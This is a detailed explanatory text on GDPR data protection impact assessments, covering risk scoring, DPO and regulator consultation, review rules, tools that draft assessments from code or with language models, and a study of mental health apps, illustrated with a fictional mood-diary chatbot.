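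In Barberá's worked example, a company assesses eight risks of a customer-service chatbot. Six of the seven likelihood criteria receive the same score for every risk, because they describe the system and not the particular threat. The average likelihood scores range only from 2 to 2.28, so all eight are "low". The average severities would all be "limited", but a stopper raises every one to "significant". All eight risks are therefore rated "high", and the company has made more than 140 ratings without learning which risk to deal with first.

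After safeguards, the severity in the example falls to "limited" and the risks to "medium", a level the company still does not accept. Barberá does not give the new scores for the individual criteria, so a reader cannot check which safeguard lowered the ratings.

The method would work even less well for the mood diary. One of the stoppers is the nature of the data, and special categories such as health data can score 4. If the company gave its chats that score, every risk involving them would have a severity of 4 and a level of "very high", whatever safeguards it added. That is a good reason to hold fewer chats, but the company couldn't use the scores to distinguish a well-protected database from an open one.

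Barberá's example also sets acceptance limits that do not depend on levels. For instance, the company must keep the risk of re-identifying people below 1%, and it accepts inaccurate datasets only if the error rate is 5% or less. These limits are easier to check than a score of 2 or 3, but they need the same care. If 1% of the diary's users were identifiable from supposedly anonymous data, that would be 400 people. The example also limits the success rate of membership-inference attacks to 1%. That limit makes sense only if the company defines success carefully, because blind guessing is right half the time when half of the test records come from the training data.

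### Whether assessors agree

Controllers score their own risks and have a reason to keep the scores low. FC Barcelona gave itself low scores in an assessment that later brought it into conflict with the Spanish regulator. Even an honest team may underestimate the faults in a system it built.

Small differences in judgement can change the outcome. The diary company lowered the severity of an intrusion from 4 to 3 because it will store chats separately from account details. But it had earlier decided that removing user numbers would not justify keeping chats for longer, because people often mention names and workplaces in the text. The same objection applies to storing chats separately. If a reviewer keeps the severity at 4, the risk score is 8 instead of 6, and the company can no longer accept the risk under its own rule.

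No published study appears to have measured how often independent assessors give the same DPIA risks the same scores. Without such evidence, there is little basis for comparing two companies' scores or treating a fall from 9 to 6 as a precise improvement. Detailed scales such as the CNIL's probably make scores more consistent because they give assessors the same examples, but this is also untested.

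A controller can test how consistent its scoring is by having two people score each risk separately before they discuss it. Ideally, one of them did not work on the product. If their scores differ, the controller should record both and the reason for its final choice. For the diary company, the intruder would be a good risk to start with.

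## Consulting, deciding and reviewing

After scoring the risks, the controller consults its DPO and, where appropriate, the people affected. It then decides whether to go ahead. It must review the assessment when the risks change.

### The DPO's advice

Article 35(2) requires the controller to seek the DPO's advice, but the DPO does not approve the DPIA. The controller decides and is responsible for the decision, so a company cannot defend a weak assessment by saying that its DPO read it.

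The controller uses the template to record the DPO's opinion and recommendations and explain how it acted on them. A controller that rejects the advice should give its reasons in writing, according to the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on DPOs. An entry that reads only "DPO consulted" is therefore of little use to a regulator.

Suppose the mood-diary company's DPO scores the risks separately from the product team. Their scores differ only on the risk that an intruder copies stored chats. The DPO keeps the severity at 4, which raises the result from 6 to 8. The company accepts the DPO's score and, as a safeguard, decides to store the key to each user's chats on that user's phone, so an intruder who copies the database cannot read them. Support staff will see a chat only if the user sends it with a complaint. The likelihood falls to 1 and the result to 4. However, a user who loses both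 the phone and a recovery code also loses the chats. The company scores that risk at 2×2=4 and accepts it.

Article 39 also makes the DPO responsible for monitoring how the organisation carries out its DPIAs. This monitoring matters after approval because planned measures can easily go unimplemented for years. In Gemeente Utrecht's *Verslag FG 2025* (2026), the Dutch city's DPO announced a 2026 investigation into whether the city had followed up the measures in its DPIAs.

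### The views of data subjects

Article 35(9) requires the controller to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", without harming commercial or public interests or the security of the processing. The Working Party's 2017 guidelines suggest, for example, surveying future customers or asking staff representatives. Obtaining consent does not count as seeking views, because a user who taps "I agree" has had no chance to influence the product.

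A controller that consults nobody must explain in the template why consultation was inappropriate or impossible. The Working Party accepts reasons such as confidential business plans or disproportionate effort. Secrecy may justify not consulting people about an unannounced product, but it would be a poor reason for the mood diary, because its users already know the chatbot.

No regulator or researcher appears to have counted how often controllers seek these views. They probably seldom do, because the wording "where appropriate" makes it easy for a busy company to skip this step.

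The diary company sends a two-page summary of its plans to 30 volunteers and an association for people with depression. Several volunteers dislike the 90-day limit on chats. The company keeps the limit but adds a reminder two weeks before it deletes a chat. The association warns that someone in crisis may feel rejected if the chatbot suddenly stops and shows a phone number, which none of the engineers had considered. The company asks its psychologists to write a message for that moment and adds a button that calls the helpline.

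### The four possible decisions

In part 6 of the template, the controller chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Rejected.** The controller abandons the processing. The EDPB mentions unacceptable risks, a failed test such as necessity, and advice from the DPO, data subjects or the regulator as possible reasons.
- **Consultation.** The controller cannot reduce the risks to an acceptable level but does not want to abandon the processing, so it consults the regulator. It also ticks this box if national law requires it to consult the regulator, or obtain its authorisation, for a task in the public interest.
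- **Approved.** The residual risks are acceptable and no national law requires consultation, so the processing may start.
- **Conditionally approved.** The processing may start only after the controller has met the conditions it lists.

Under the last option, a company has to fix the problems before launch. If a chatbot is acceptable only with crisis detection, the detection has to work before users can open the chatbot.

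A responsible official, such as the chief executive, must formally approve the DPIA. The template has separate dates for completion and approval. The written justification for the decision is optional, but a regulator would probably look there first, so a controller should fill it in, especially if it is accepting a risk that could kill someone.

### Prior consultation

Article 36(1) requires a controller to consult the regulator before processing if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller to mitigate ...". Read literally, this would cover almost every DPIA, because most processing that needs one would be high-risk without safeguards. The Working Party and the EDPB instead apply the duty when the risk is still high after the controller has chosen its safeguards. Recital 84 of the GDPR supports their reading.

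The controller sends the regulator the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards, the DPO's contact details and, where relevant, the division of responsibilities between the organisations involved. If the regulator thinks the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice. It can add six weeks for complex cases, but must announce the extension within a month of receiving the request. It can pause these time limits while it waits for information. If the diary company sent a complete request on 7 December 2026, it could expect any advice by 1 February 2027, or by 15 March with an extension.

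The regulator can also use its ordinary powers, including the power to ban the processing. Under Recital 94, it may still intervene after the deadline, so its silence does not mean approval. Rijo notes that a controller that fails to consult when it should risks the same maximum fine as one that skips the DPIA.

There appears to be no published EU-wide count of these consultations, and other figures are easy to mistake for counts of them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported 1,222 supervision engagements in its *Annual Report 2025*, but these cover many kinds of contact with organisations. It also commented on 77 proposed laws and rules, and it calls this work "prior consultation" too.

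Even a reliable count of consultations would be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that companies usually find good safeguards, or that they score their risks just low enough to avoid a consultation. The diary company's product team would have avoided one for the intruder risk by rating the severity at 3. Companies have reason to score risks low because a consultation can delay a launch by months and draws the regulator's attention to the product's worst problem.

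### The Irish review of ChatGPT Agent

Regulators also examine products before launch without a formal consultation under Article 36. In February 2025 OpenAI told the Irish Data Protection Commission that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent in the EU. The product carries out multi-step tasks for users, such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table. OpenAI trained it to ask for confirmation before significant actions, such as completing a booking or logging in to a private account.

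The Data Protection Commission reviewed OpenAI's DPIA and other documents during what it called "pre-launch engagement". It then requested a technical demonstration of the product's back end, which users do not see, to check the protections OpenAI had described. OpenAI showed it the system and its security measures.

The regulator concluded that OpenAI needed to give users better basic information about this new kind of technology, and that the notices people saw when they first opened the product should be more specific to it. OpenAI made three changes:

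- It revised the "safety and privacy" section of its help article.
- It added a link to that section to the introductory screens.
- It added text to those screens about the importance of monitoring the agent, given how much authority it has to act for the user.

OpenAI launched the product in the EU in July 2025, about five months after it first contacted the regulator.

The demonstration is probably the most useful part of this case for other controllers, because a DPIA can describe a safeguard that does not work, and a regulator that reads only the document may not notice. The published changes, however, all concern what OpenAI tells users, and the regulator reported no change to the data the agent processes or the actions it can take. The protections may already have been adequate, but the public account is too short to show it. The review was also not an approval. The regulator wrote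 about Meta's AI training that, "as with all its engagements", it had not approved the processing or found it compliant.

A smaller case from the same year, closer to the mood diary, involved Etsy, an online marketplace that wanted to launch a customer-support chatbot built on another company's product. The regulator was concerned that customers would not know what data the chatbot processed or how long Etsy kept it. Before the launch in September 2025, Etsy made two changes that the diary company could also make in an afternoon: it added a link to its help article on the chatbot's first screen and stated in its privacy policy how long it keeps chat transcripts.

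*DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, recommends contacting the regulator early about new technologies. That is sensible advice for a company unsure about its safeguards, but an informal conversation does not replace a consultation that Article 36 requires.

### When to review the assessment

Under Article 35(11), the controller must, where necessary, check whether it is processing data as the DPIA describes, at least when the risk changes. The EDPB template has two logs for recording changes, one for the processing and one for the DPIA. The EDPB also wants controllers to plan how they will monitor and update their safeguards after launch. But the EDPB does not explain what to do about software that changes every week, or a model that the vendor replaces.

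Repeating the whole DPIA for every release would be absurd, and most teams would soon stop doing it properly. A workable rule is for the developer to answer five questions before each release:

1. Does the release collect new personal data, or use existing data for a new purpose?
2. Does it send data to a new recipient, or add or update outside code that might do so?
3. Does it keep any data for longer?
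4. Does it change the model, its instructions, its filters or the data it receives?
5. Does it weaken or remove a safeguard listed in the DPIA?

If every answer is no, the release can go ahead and the DPIA stays as it is. If any answer is yes, the developer and the DPO check the affected entries and rescore the affected risks before the release. They need to redo the necessity test only if the data, purpose, recipients or retention period change. If a residual risk rises above the company's limit, the release is delayed.

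The diary company would need a minute to clear a new colour for the mood scale, but longer to clear an update to the code that sends push notifications, because somebody would have to check what the new version transmits.

A vendor may change the model behind the same interface, so the chatbot behaves differently even though the company has not changed its code. The company should therefore choose a fixed version of the model if the vendor offers one, and ask for notice before the vendor withdraws it. Before switching models, it should repeat its safety tests with some new conversations and check whether the vendor's terms, server locations or retention periods have changed. A better model still needs testing, because it may also be better at inferring users' illnesses from the same messages.

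The same checks are needed if the vendor retrains the model. If the company itself trained a model on its users' chats, the answer to question 1 would also be yes.

Complaints, security incidents, newly discovered attacks and new groups of users should also lead to a review. A review date should be set in advance as well, because an app can grow from 40,000 users to 400,000 without any release that looks important. The Data Protection Commission set a similar deadline for LinkedIn, which must report on how well its safeguards work within five months of starting to train AI models on members' data.

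### Whether to publish

Publication is voluntary, but controllers state in the template whether they will publish the DPIA, share it externally or do neither. The EDPB says that publishing may be good practice for transparency, but that controllers should leave out sensitive information, such as security details. The Working Party's 2017 guidelines recommend that controllers consider publishing at least a summary.

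Publishing an assessment lets users see which risks a company found and accepted. Researchers can compare it with what the software does without having to ask for an unpublished report. Other organisations can reuse the work, as the University of Twente did with the Dutch assessment of Copilot. Authors may also be more careful if they know outsiders will read their reasoning.

But publishing a full DPIA can help attackers and may reveal trade secrets. It can also expose the company to complaints and lawsuits, so its lawyers may remove every frank sentence first. An internal DPIA that records that the chatbot gave harmful advice in 22 of 400 tests is more useful than a public one that describes the chatbot as "generally safe".

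Publishing a summary of the assessment is usually the best compromise, provided the company does not turn it into advertising. The summary should include the data flows, retention periods, main risks with their scores, test results and conditions. The company can keep details of its servers and encryption keys in the internal version.

### The decision on the mood diary

The diary company should have completed its DPIA before it first offered the chatbot. Completing it late does not undo that breach, but the company still has to decide what to do with the chatbot. It switches the chatbot off because the risk of harmful advice scores 8, above the company's limit of 6.

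The company could consult the regulator about the existing design. Instead, it decides that the model will stop writing its own replies and only choose from 300 written by the psychologists. None of these replies agrees with a user's plan or comments on medication, so even a badly chosen one is unlikely to be dangerous. The chatbot also can no longer present a guessed diagnosis as fact. The company finds in tests that diary entries barely improve the choice of reply, so it stops sending them to the vendor. The redesign will make the chatbot duller for users.

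The decision could read:

> The company completed this DPIA on 2 December 2026, and the chief executive conditionally approved it on 4 December. The diary may continue. Its current version does not contain the analytics kit, and the server refuses older versions. The chatbot may return only after the company has met three conditions. First, the chatbot must send only the psychologists' replies and give no harmful reply in 400 new test conversations. Second, users' phones must hold the keys to their stored chats, and the last backup containing readable chats must have expired. Third, the deletion program must have erased all chats more than 90 days old, after users have had 30 days to save them. The company expects the risk of harmful advice to fall to 1×4=4. It accepts this risk despite its severity because the model cannot write its own text and the crisis detection remains in place. Passing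 the test would not be enough on its own, because the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. The company also accepts the two other risks with a severity of 4, because the analytics firm no longer receives any data and an intruder who copied the stored chats could not read them. The DPO agrees with this decision. The head of product will report on the conditions by 26 February 2027. The company will publish a summary when the chatbot returns. It will review the DPIA on 1 June 2027 and every year after that, or earlier if a release or an incident changes the risks.

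## Tools that draft assessments from code or with language models

A DPIA can describe the software incorrectly from the start, because the DPO often cannot read the code and the developers may not know which details matter legally. Some research tools address this problem by extracting data flows from the code. Others use language models to suggest risks and safeguards, usually from a written description of the system.

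Most organisations seem not to use tools that draft assessments from code or with language models. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025. The interviewees most often mentioned the CNIL's method and software, followed by Excel and OneTrust, a commercial compliance platform. With tools like these, somebody still has to find out what the assessed software does and enter it by hand. One consultant complained that OneTrust and similar products give high, medium and low ratings based on opinion instead of evidence.

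### The privacy flow-graph

Tang and Østvold (2022), in *Assessing Software Privacy using the Privacy Flow-Graph*, described an early method for Java programs. It uses static analysis, which means examining code without running it, and has five steps:

1. **Mark the sources.** A source is a function that brings data into the program, for example by reading a text box or a file. The researchers listed 158 such functions in Java's standard library and 257 in popular outside libraries.
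2. **Mark the sinks.** A sink is a function that sends data out, for example to a log, a file or the network. They listed 350 and 365 of these.
3. **Trace the data.** Starting from each source, the tool follows the data from function to function, ideally to a sink. The traces together form the graph.
4. **Simplify the graph.** A script merges steps from the same part of the code and replaces long technical names with a few symbols, such as one for security and one for logging in.
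5. **Answer the DPIA's questions.** The DPO and the developers use the graph to answer six questions: where the data come from, how the software processes them, whether it transforms them, whether it shares them, how sensitive they are and how it protects them.

The researchers tried this on 17,710 lines of code from the messaging service Signal and found 11 flows. In one, a message passes from the text box through Signal's encryption code to the function that sends it to the server. A DPO could write in the DPIA that messages leave the phone encrypted, and a developer could check the functions named in the full trace.

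Tang and Østvold also analysed part of the file-storage service NextCloud, but they did not test the graphs with DPOs or measure how many flows the tool missed. They expected it to miss a significant number, because it recognises only functions on its lists and modern programs use hundreds of outside libraries.

The simplified graph can also mislead. The script identifies "security" steps by fragments of names, including "encrypt" but also "db", "send" and "connect". A function that sends data to an advertiser could get the same symbol as one that encrypts data, and a DPO would have to read the label to tell the two functions apart. Even when a step does encrypt data, the graph does not show whether the company keeps its keys safe.

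Suppose the diary company had run the tool on the version of its app that still contained the analytics kit. The tool would trace an entry from the diary's text box only to the point where the app sends it to the company's server. The company would need a second analysis, of the server's code, to find the line that passes the text to the model vendor. The kit would be harder to detect, because its own code can read text from the screen and the tool does not examine that code. No analysis of the company's code could show that the vendor keeps messages in its logs for 30 days.

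### Later work on Android apps

In *Advancing Android Privacy Assessments with Automation*, Khedkar, Schlichtig and Bodden (2024) of Paderborn University proposed translating such traces into legal terms. They presented only mock-ups and examples made by hand, but their group has since built and tested two tools.

The first, SliceViz, shows developers the parts of an Android app that handle personal data. Khedkar, Mohan and colleagues tested it with 12 computer-science students in *Visualizing Privacy-Relevant Data Flows in Android Applications* (2025). They discarded the results of one beginner who needed a lot of help. In each of two small apps, 10 of the remaining 11 students correctly identified the privacy-relevant data. SliceViz scored 63.96 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, slightly below the usual benchmark of 68.

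These results are encouraging but weak evidence. No group did the same tasks without the tool, so it is unclear how much the tool helped. The graphs also had at most 20 steps. Graphs of real apps often have more than 100, and people in the pilot studies struggled with graphs of more than 50.

SliceViz also grades each flow from A to F by what happens to the data. Storing data once gets a C, while sharing them repeatedly with third parties gets an F. It separately rates how easily the data identify someone. Neither rating measures how much harm the content could do, so a diary entry about suicide could get a better grade than a phone's model number.

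The second tool, Assessor View, is for DPOs and lawyers. It translates code into terms from the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a standard list of privacy concepts, so that a DPO sees "collects location" instead of a function name. It also checks five simple rules based on the GDPR. Khedkar, Schlichtig and colleagues, in *Between Law and Code* (2026), manually checked 293 translated concepts and found 281 (96%) correct. The other 12 were mostly complex statements that the tool deliberately labels in general terms.

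They then interviewed 16 privacy experts, 14 of whom tried the tool. Thirteen agreed that it helped to identify possible violations, and it scored 75.41 for usability. These results reflect the experts' opinions of the tool. The researchers could not measure how often the GDPR warnings were wrong, because nobody has built a suitable set of test apps. One expert said he could not judge the warnings' accuracy without seeing the app itself.

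Some of Assessor View's warnings may be mistaken. It reports a possible violation of Article 25 when an app processes personal data without pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes), but Article 25 mentions pseudonymisation only as an example of a safeguard. A mood diary has to show users their own entries, so it could trigger the warning without violating the article.

An assessment can also overstate an app's compliance. In their 2024 proposal, Khedkar and colleagues treated an app that hashes a phone number, turning it into a code by a fixed calculation, as complying with Article 25. But an attacker can recover the number by hashing every possible phone number and looking for a match. The researchers themselves called hashing a weak technique for this reason in the SliceViz paper.

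The newest work combines code analysis with a language model. In *PrivDev*, Bernbeck, Ramalho and colleagues (2026) matched the 122 types of personal data that a commercial code scanner can detect to the Data Privacy Vocabulary. They matched 43 types by exact name and used a language model to propose matches for the other 79. Nine software and law practitioners and students judged all 79 proposed matches. Excluding "unclear" answers, pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how many matches were correct.

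PrivDev also links each type of data to GDPR articles that may be relevant. Bernbeck and colleagues describe these links as cues for a human reviewer and did not check them against case law.

### Language models that look for threats

Several tools apply language models to the LINDDUN threat categories. In *PILLAR* (2024), copies of a model play roles such as privacy expert and developer and debate which threats apply. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that such debates can make the results more accurate and complete, and that models running on an organisation's own computers could match those in the cloud. Local models would suit a company that does not want to send a description of its security weaknesses to an outside vendor.

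*PriMod4AI* (2026) describes a similar tool for AI systems and compares it with PILLAR, showing which LINDDUN categories each tool found for each data flow in systems such as face authentication. The paper does not claim that either tool is better. This caution is justified, because a tool could find all seven categories in every data flow by listing them every time.

A tool is also unlikely to find risks that are missing from the catalogue it uses. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) extends LINDDUN because the original does not fully cover the risks of generative AI. A tool that relied on the original might analyse the diary's database well but miss risks in its chatbot.

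### Comparing models with expert assessments

The most informative test so far uses American PIAs, which federal agencies must publish. For *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 499 of them and kept the 73 in which they could cleanly separate the description of the system from the analysis of its risks. They gave five language models the descriptions and asked each for up to 10 risks and 10 safeguards. Another model then compared the answers with the 451 passages on risks and 831 on safeguards in the agencies' documents.

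The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's suggestions that match the experts' list with the share of that list the model finds. A perfect match scores 1.

| What they compared with the agency's assessment | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning step by step | 0.397 | 0.423 |
| Weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, answering directly | 0.215 | 0.298 |
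| The experts' assessment of a different system | 0.187 | 0.193 |

The last row is a baseline. An assessment of the wrong system still gets some points because many systems share risks such as unauthorised access. The weakest model did little better than this baseline at finding risks. The best model found on average 42% of the agency's risks, and 44% of the risks it suggested were on the agency's list.

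Across all the models, the miss rate was 30.5% for security breaches and unauthorised access, but 91.2% for obstacles to seeing, correcting or challenging one's data. For the mood diary, such a model would probably list the risk that an intruder could copy the chats, but would be much less likely to list the risk that a user could not correct a false statement the chatbot had made about them.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that current models are not yet suitable for automating formal assessments. The conclusion is fair for the five models they tested, but all five are small and far less capable than the best models available in late 2026. The researchers also suggest that larger models alone will not solve the problem, but their evidence is mainly a comparison of two versions of Qwen2.5, both tiny by current standards. A leading model might do considerably better.

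The scores are also hard to interpret. If a model outputs a real risk that the agency overlooked, the benchmark counts it as an error. No second team of experts assessed the same systems, so nobody knows whether people would score 0.9 or 0.5.

In other ways the test was easier than real work. The models received clear descriptions that the agencies had already written, whereas a small company would first have to find out what its own software does. The benchmark also omits the necessity and proportionality assessment that the GDPR requires. No published study appears to have compared a language model with human experts on a complete Article 35 DPIA.

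### What a tool can fill in

The four elements of Article 35(7) differ in how much a tool can contribute:

| Element | What a tool can supply | What people must add |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Types of data, storage locations and recipients visible in the code | Purposes, contracts, and what vendors do with the data |
| Necessity and proportionality | Data that the app collects but never uses, possible alternatives | Whether an alternative works well enough, and whether the benefits justify the intrusion |
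| Risks | Known threats from a catalogue | Harms particular to these users, with their likelihood and severity |
| Measures | Standard safeguards, and signs of them in the code | Evidence that they work, and a decision on the remaining risk |

Purpose is the most important gap in the first row because the rest of the assessment depends on it. One DPO told Khedkar and colleagues that purpose is difficult to detect from source code. The same line of code could store a chat for the user to reread or for the company to train a model on later.

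The experts also wanted people to keep the final decision. A legal researcher thought automated tools were useful for mapping data but that accepting a risk "should be done manually". The company's management is accountable for accepting a risk, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of harmful advice, so somebody there has to understand and agree with the decision, even if a language model writes the paragraph accepting it.

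### Whether a draft is better than nothing

Automated drafting could have hidden the diary company's mistake over its 24-month retention period, which was noticed only because someone had to justify the figure. A language model could easily have supplied a plausible reason, such as letting users reread their chats, and the company might then have kept every chat for two years.

A fluent draft can also hide missing facts. When the company wrote "unknown" beside the analytics firm's retention period, it knew it had to ask. If a model had filled in "12 months" because that is a common period, probably nobody would have checked.

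However, people also write thoughtless assessments without AI. Several professionals interviewed by Wairimu and colleagues described the lighter assessments they had seen as close to box-ticking. An expert in the Assessor View study said that many application owners mark everything as low risk to avoid review by the DPO. Code analysis makes this harder because it reports a data flow to an advertising firm whatever risk level the owner chose.

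For a small company that would otherwise do nothing, a draft is worth having as a list of things to investigate, but it should not count as a finished DPIA. The company would be wise to let tools draft the data inventory and the list of threats, and to write the necessity test and the final decision itself. Zheng and colleagues required their models to quote the passage supporting each risk. The company could similarly require a source for every fact in a draft and leave the field blank if there is none.

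A team that lists its own risks before seeing the model's suggestions can use them to find risks it missed, while a team that starts from the model's list may only edit the wording. *Privy* (2025), a tool for people who develop AI products, takes users through the product, its uses and the AI capabilities it needs before they select the most relevant and severe risks. It comes in a language-model version and a worksheet version, so a team can follow the same steps without AI.

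Code analysis may be most useful after launch. The diary company could run it before every release and compare the results with those from the previous release. A new recipient in the results would prompt a review of the DPIA, even if the developer had forgotten that an updated library sends data to another firm. The company would still need to record the app's network traffic from time to time to catch transfers that the analysis misses.

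## Checking whether app developers have done one

Researchers can test an app for leaks without the developer's help, but to find out whether the developer has written a DPIA, they have to ask for a copy or search for a published one.

For *On the privacy of mental health apps* (2022), Iwaya, Babar and colleagues tested 27 popular Android apps for privacy and security faults and asked each company for its privacy impact assessment. The preprint came out in January and the journal version in November.

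### How 250 apps became 27

The researchers searched Google's app store for free mental health apps in English, with the location set to Australia. The store returned 250 apps, its maximum for one search. They kept the 37 apps in the medical or the health and fitness category that had at least 100,000 downloads and a rating above four stars.

Two researchers then tried out each app and kept 27. They dropped nine that did not collect and transmit personal data. They dropped another because it had a forum, and analysing it would have meant collecting other users' posts, which needed a full ethics application.

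Many of these apps resembled the fictional mood diary. Thirteen offered a journal, diary or planner, 12 tracked moods or habits, and five had a chatbot. Most were probably much bigger than it, since 12 had over a million downloads each. Sample logs in the preprint by Iwaya and colleagues are dated August and September 2020, so the tests took place more than two years after the GDPR began to apply, but before chatbots built on large language models became common.

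### What the tests found

The researchers first examined the code of all 27 apps with MobSF, a free security-testing tool. MobSF starts each app at 100 points, subtracts 15 for every serious finding and 10 for every warning, and adds 5 for every good practice. An app with 15 points or fewer is at "critical" risk, so six serious findings are enough if no good practices offset them. Twenty apps (74%) were at critical risk and another four were at high risk.

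These scores count warning signs and do not prove that anyone could break into an app. MobSF also raises many false alarms about some kinds of fault, so the researchers checked several kinds by hand. They found that 15 apps contained random-number generators too predictable for encryption, though they did not trace whether the apps always used them for security.

Next, they ran the apps on a simulated phone, used all the free features, and recorded the network traffic, logs and stored files. Eight apps would not run on it, so the results cover only 19:

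- The apps contacted 11.9 servers on average, and on average third parties owned 82% of an app's servers. The numbers ranged from 1 to 64. Eleven of the 19 apps contacted ten or fewer, so a few apps with very many connections pulled up the average.
- Fifteen apps stored personal information, such as email addresses and passwords, unencrypted on the phone. Someone who stole the phone or obtained a backup might be able to read it.
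- Two apps exposed the user's email address and password in web requests.

Apps have good reason to contact some outside servers, because they need hosting and payment services. But one app sent the user's email address to an outside marketing service at login, and another sent a record of the user's journaling activity to a logging service over an unencrypted connection. A company should discover data flows like these when it draws the diagram for its DPIA.

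According to Iwaya and colleagues, the developers could have found most of the coding faults themselves by running MobSF.

### How the companies replied

While testing the apps, the researchers wrote to the companies at the addresses listed in the app store and asked for details of their public PIA reports. They received these replies:

| Reply | Companies | Share of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Had done a PIA and supplied it | 2 | 7% |
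| Had done a PIA but did not supply it | 1 | 4% |
| Had not done a PIA | 4 | 15% |
| No answer | 20 | 74% |

The two reports were "relatively brief" and lacked enough detail about the apps' systems and components. Neither would necessarily have satisfied Article 35. The researchers never saw the third company's PIA, so it may have been better or worse.

After finishing the tests, the researchers sent every company a report on the faults in its app and asked it to say within 30 days whether it had fixed them. Seven companies replied and 20 did not. Three of the seven said they had fixed the faults or were fixing them, and one of these three checked every fault on the list and asked for more feedback. The paper does not say whether the same seven companies answered both messages.

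### What the replies allow

Three companies said they had done a PIA, and the 20 silent ones may or may not have. The true number is therefore between 3 and 23 of 27, or between 11% and 85%, even if every company that replied told the truth. The result depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the silent companies:

| Silent companies that had done a PIA | Total with a PIA | Share of 27 |
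|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11% |
| 5 of 20 | 8 | 30% |
| 10 of 20 | 13 | 48% |
| All 20 | 23 | 85% |

For most of the 27 companies to have done a PIA, at least 11 of the silent ones must have done one.

Among the companies that answered, the share was 3 of 7, or 43%. This is a poor estimate for the whole group. Even if the seven were a random sample of app companies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 82%. They were not a random sample, because each company chose whether to reply. Companies that take privacy seriously were probably more likely to answer, in which case 43% is too high.

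### Whether the study shows widespread non-compliance

Iwaya and colleagues write that the replies suggest "a high non-compliance rate". This is a reasonable inference, because a company with a finished PIA could have said so in one sentence at no risk, while a company without one would have had to admit a possible breach of the law to strangers. Companies that didn't reply were therefore probably less likely to have a PIA than those that did.

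But companies ignore researchers for many other reasons. Twenty of these companies did not even respond to a free list of faults in their own product. The address in an app store may lead to a support inbox where nobody knows what a PIA is, and some messages never arrive. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026), a survey of German companies, reports that mail to the standard address for reporting security problems bounced in almost half of cases.

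Other researchers have also received few replies from companies. *You Can't Trust Your Tag Neither* (2023) studied Google's tool for managing tracking code on websites. An updated version reports that the researchers wrote to 15 companies in November 2024 about possible legal violations, and that only five had replied by March 2025.

Companies answer more often when the law requires it. For *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023), researchers used a right under Californian law to request their own personal data from about 110 app developers, and 80 (73%) gave a substantive answer. In the mental health study, where companies were free to ignore the request, only seven of 27 (26%) answered. The two groups of companies differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the silence had little to do with whether a PIA existed.

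Publishing a DPIA is voluntary. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the common criticisms of DPIAs, along with the lack of any built-in review by outside researchers.

A company may have done a DPIA without publishing any of it. The fictional diary company finished a detailed DPIA on 2 December 2026 but will not publish a summary until its chatbot returns. If someone asked for the "public PIA report" on 3 December, a support employee might search the website, find nothing and close the ticket. The person asking could not then distinguish the company from one that had never done a DPIA.

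It is also unclear how many of the 27 companies had to comply with the GDPR. The apps came from 11 countries on four continents, mostly North America and Europe. The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Offering an English-language app that Europeans can download does not necessarily meet that test. Iwaya and colleagues did not establish which companies met it, so they could not calculate a reliable rate of non-compliance. Apps this popular probably have many European users, so the GDPR may well have covered most of the companies.

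The researchers' view that these apps are high-risk is convincing for apps that record moods or offer therapy to hundreds of thousands of people. It is less certain that every app in the sample is high-risk, because a single item of personal data, such as a username, was enough for inclusion. But even a username can reveal that someone uses a mental health service.

The results probably look better than they would for the whole market because the study covered only popular apps. All 27 apps had a privacy policy, whereas earlier studies had found one for only 46% of dementia apps and 19% of diabetes apps. Iwaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of users the 27 apps have. Companies with millions of users can usually afford a lawyer or a DPO, so PIAs may be rarer among small developers such as the diary company. The study offers no direct evidence on this because it excluded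 apps with fewer than 100,000 downloads.

The strongest evidence of non-compliance is therefore that four companies said they had not done a PIA. If the GDPR applied to all four and their processing was high-risk, at least 15% of the sample broke the law. The real figure is probably higher, but the study cannot show by how much.

In their 2024 review of PIAs in practice, Iwaya and colleagues state the app study's finding more firmly than the study did, citing it as evidence of a "low prevalence" of PIAs for highly sensitive systems. They found only four quantitative studies among the 45 publications they reviewed, so they had little other evidence to check the claim against.

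### A missing PIA as a threat in itself

Iwaya and colleagues sorted the problems they found into LINDDUN's seven categories of privacy threat. They treated a missing PIA as a separate problem and put it in two categories, unawareness and non-compliance. They reasoned that a company without a PIA has not considered how sharing data affects its users and has not given them enough information.

This is reasonable for the four companies that said they had done no PIA. But the finding also includes the 20 that did not answer, so 24 apps are recorded as having the problem, although the researchers confirmed it for only four.

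The researchers also put the failure to answer the later fault report in the same two categories. They could therefore count two privacy problems against a company that never reads its email, even if its app handled data perfectly.

The paper reports an average of 22.3 threat mappings per app. An app's total depends partly on whether its developer replied and whether the app ran on the simulated phone, because the researchers could not check several categories for apps that did not run. The totals are therefore a poor basis for ranking the apps.

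### Whether a PIA prevented faults

The paper does not compare the faults in apps with and without a PIA, so it cannot show whether assessments prevent faults. The published threat totals don't allow a fair comparison either, because a missing PIA adds to an app's total. Apps without one would tend to look worse even if their code were identical.

Without those entries, the comparison would still have only three apps on one side and four on the other. The companies would also differ in ways that affect both their paperwork and their code. For example, a large company with a privacy team might write a PIA and encrypt its files, even if the PIA didn't lead to the encryption.

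All but one of the 27 apps had sensitive information, such as passwords or access keys, written directly into their code. At least two of the three companies that reported a PIA must therefore have had this fault in their apps. The fault remained despite their PIAs, although some of the keys may have been harmless.

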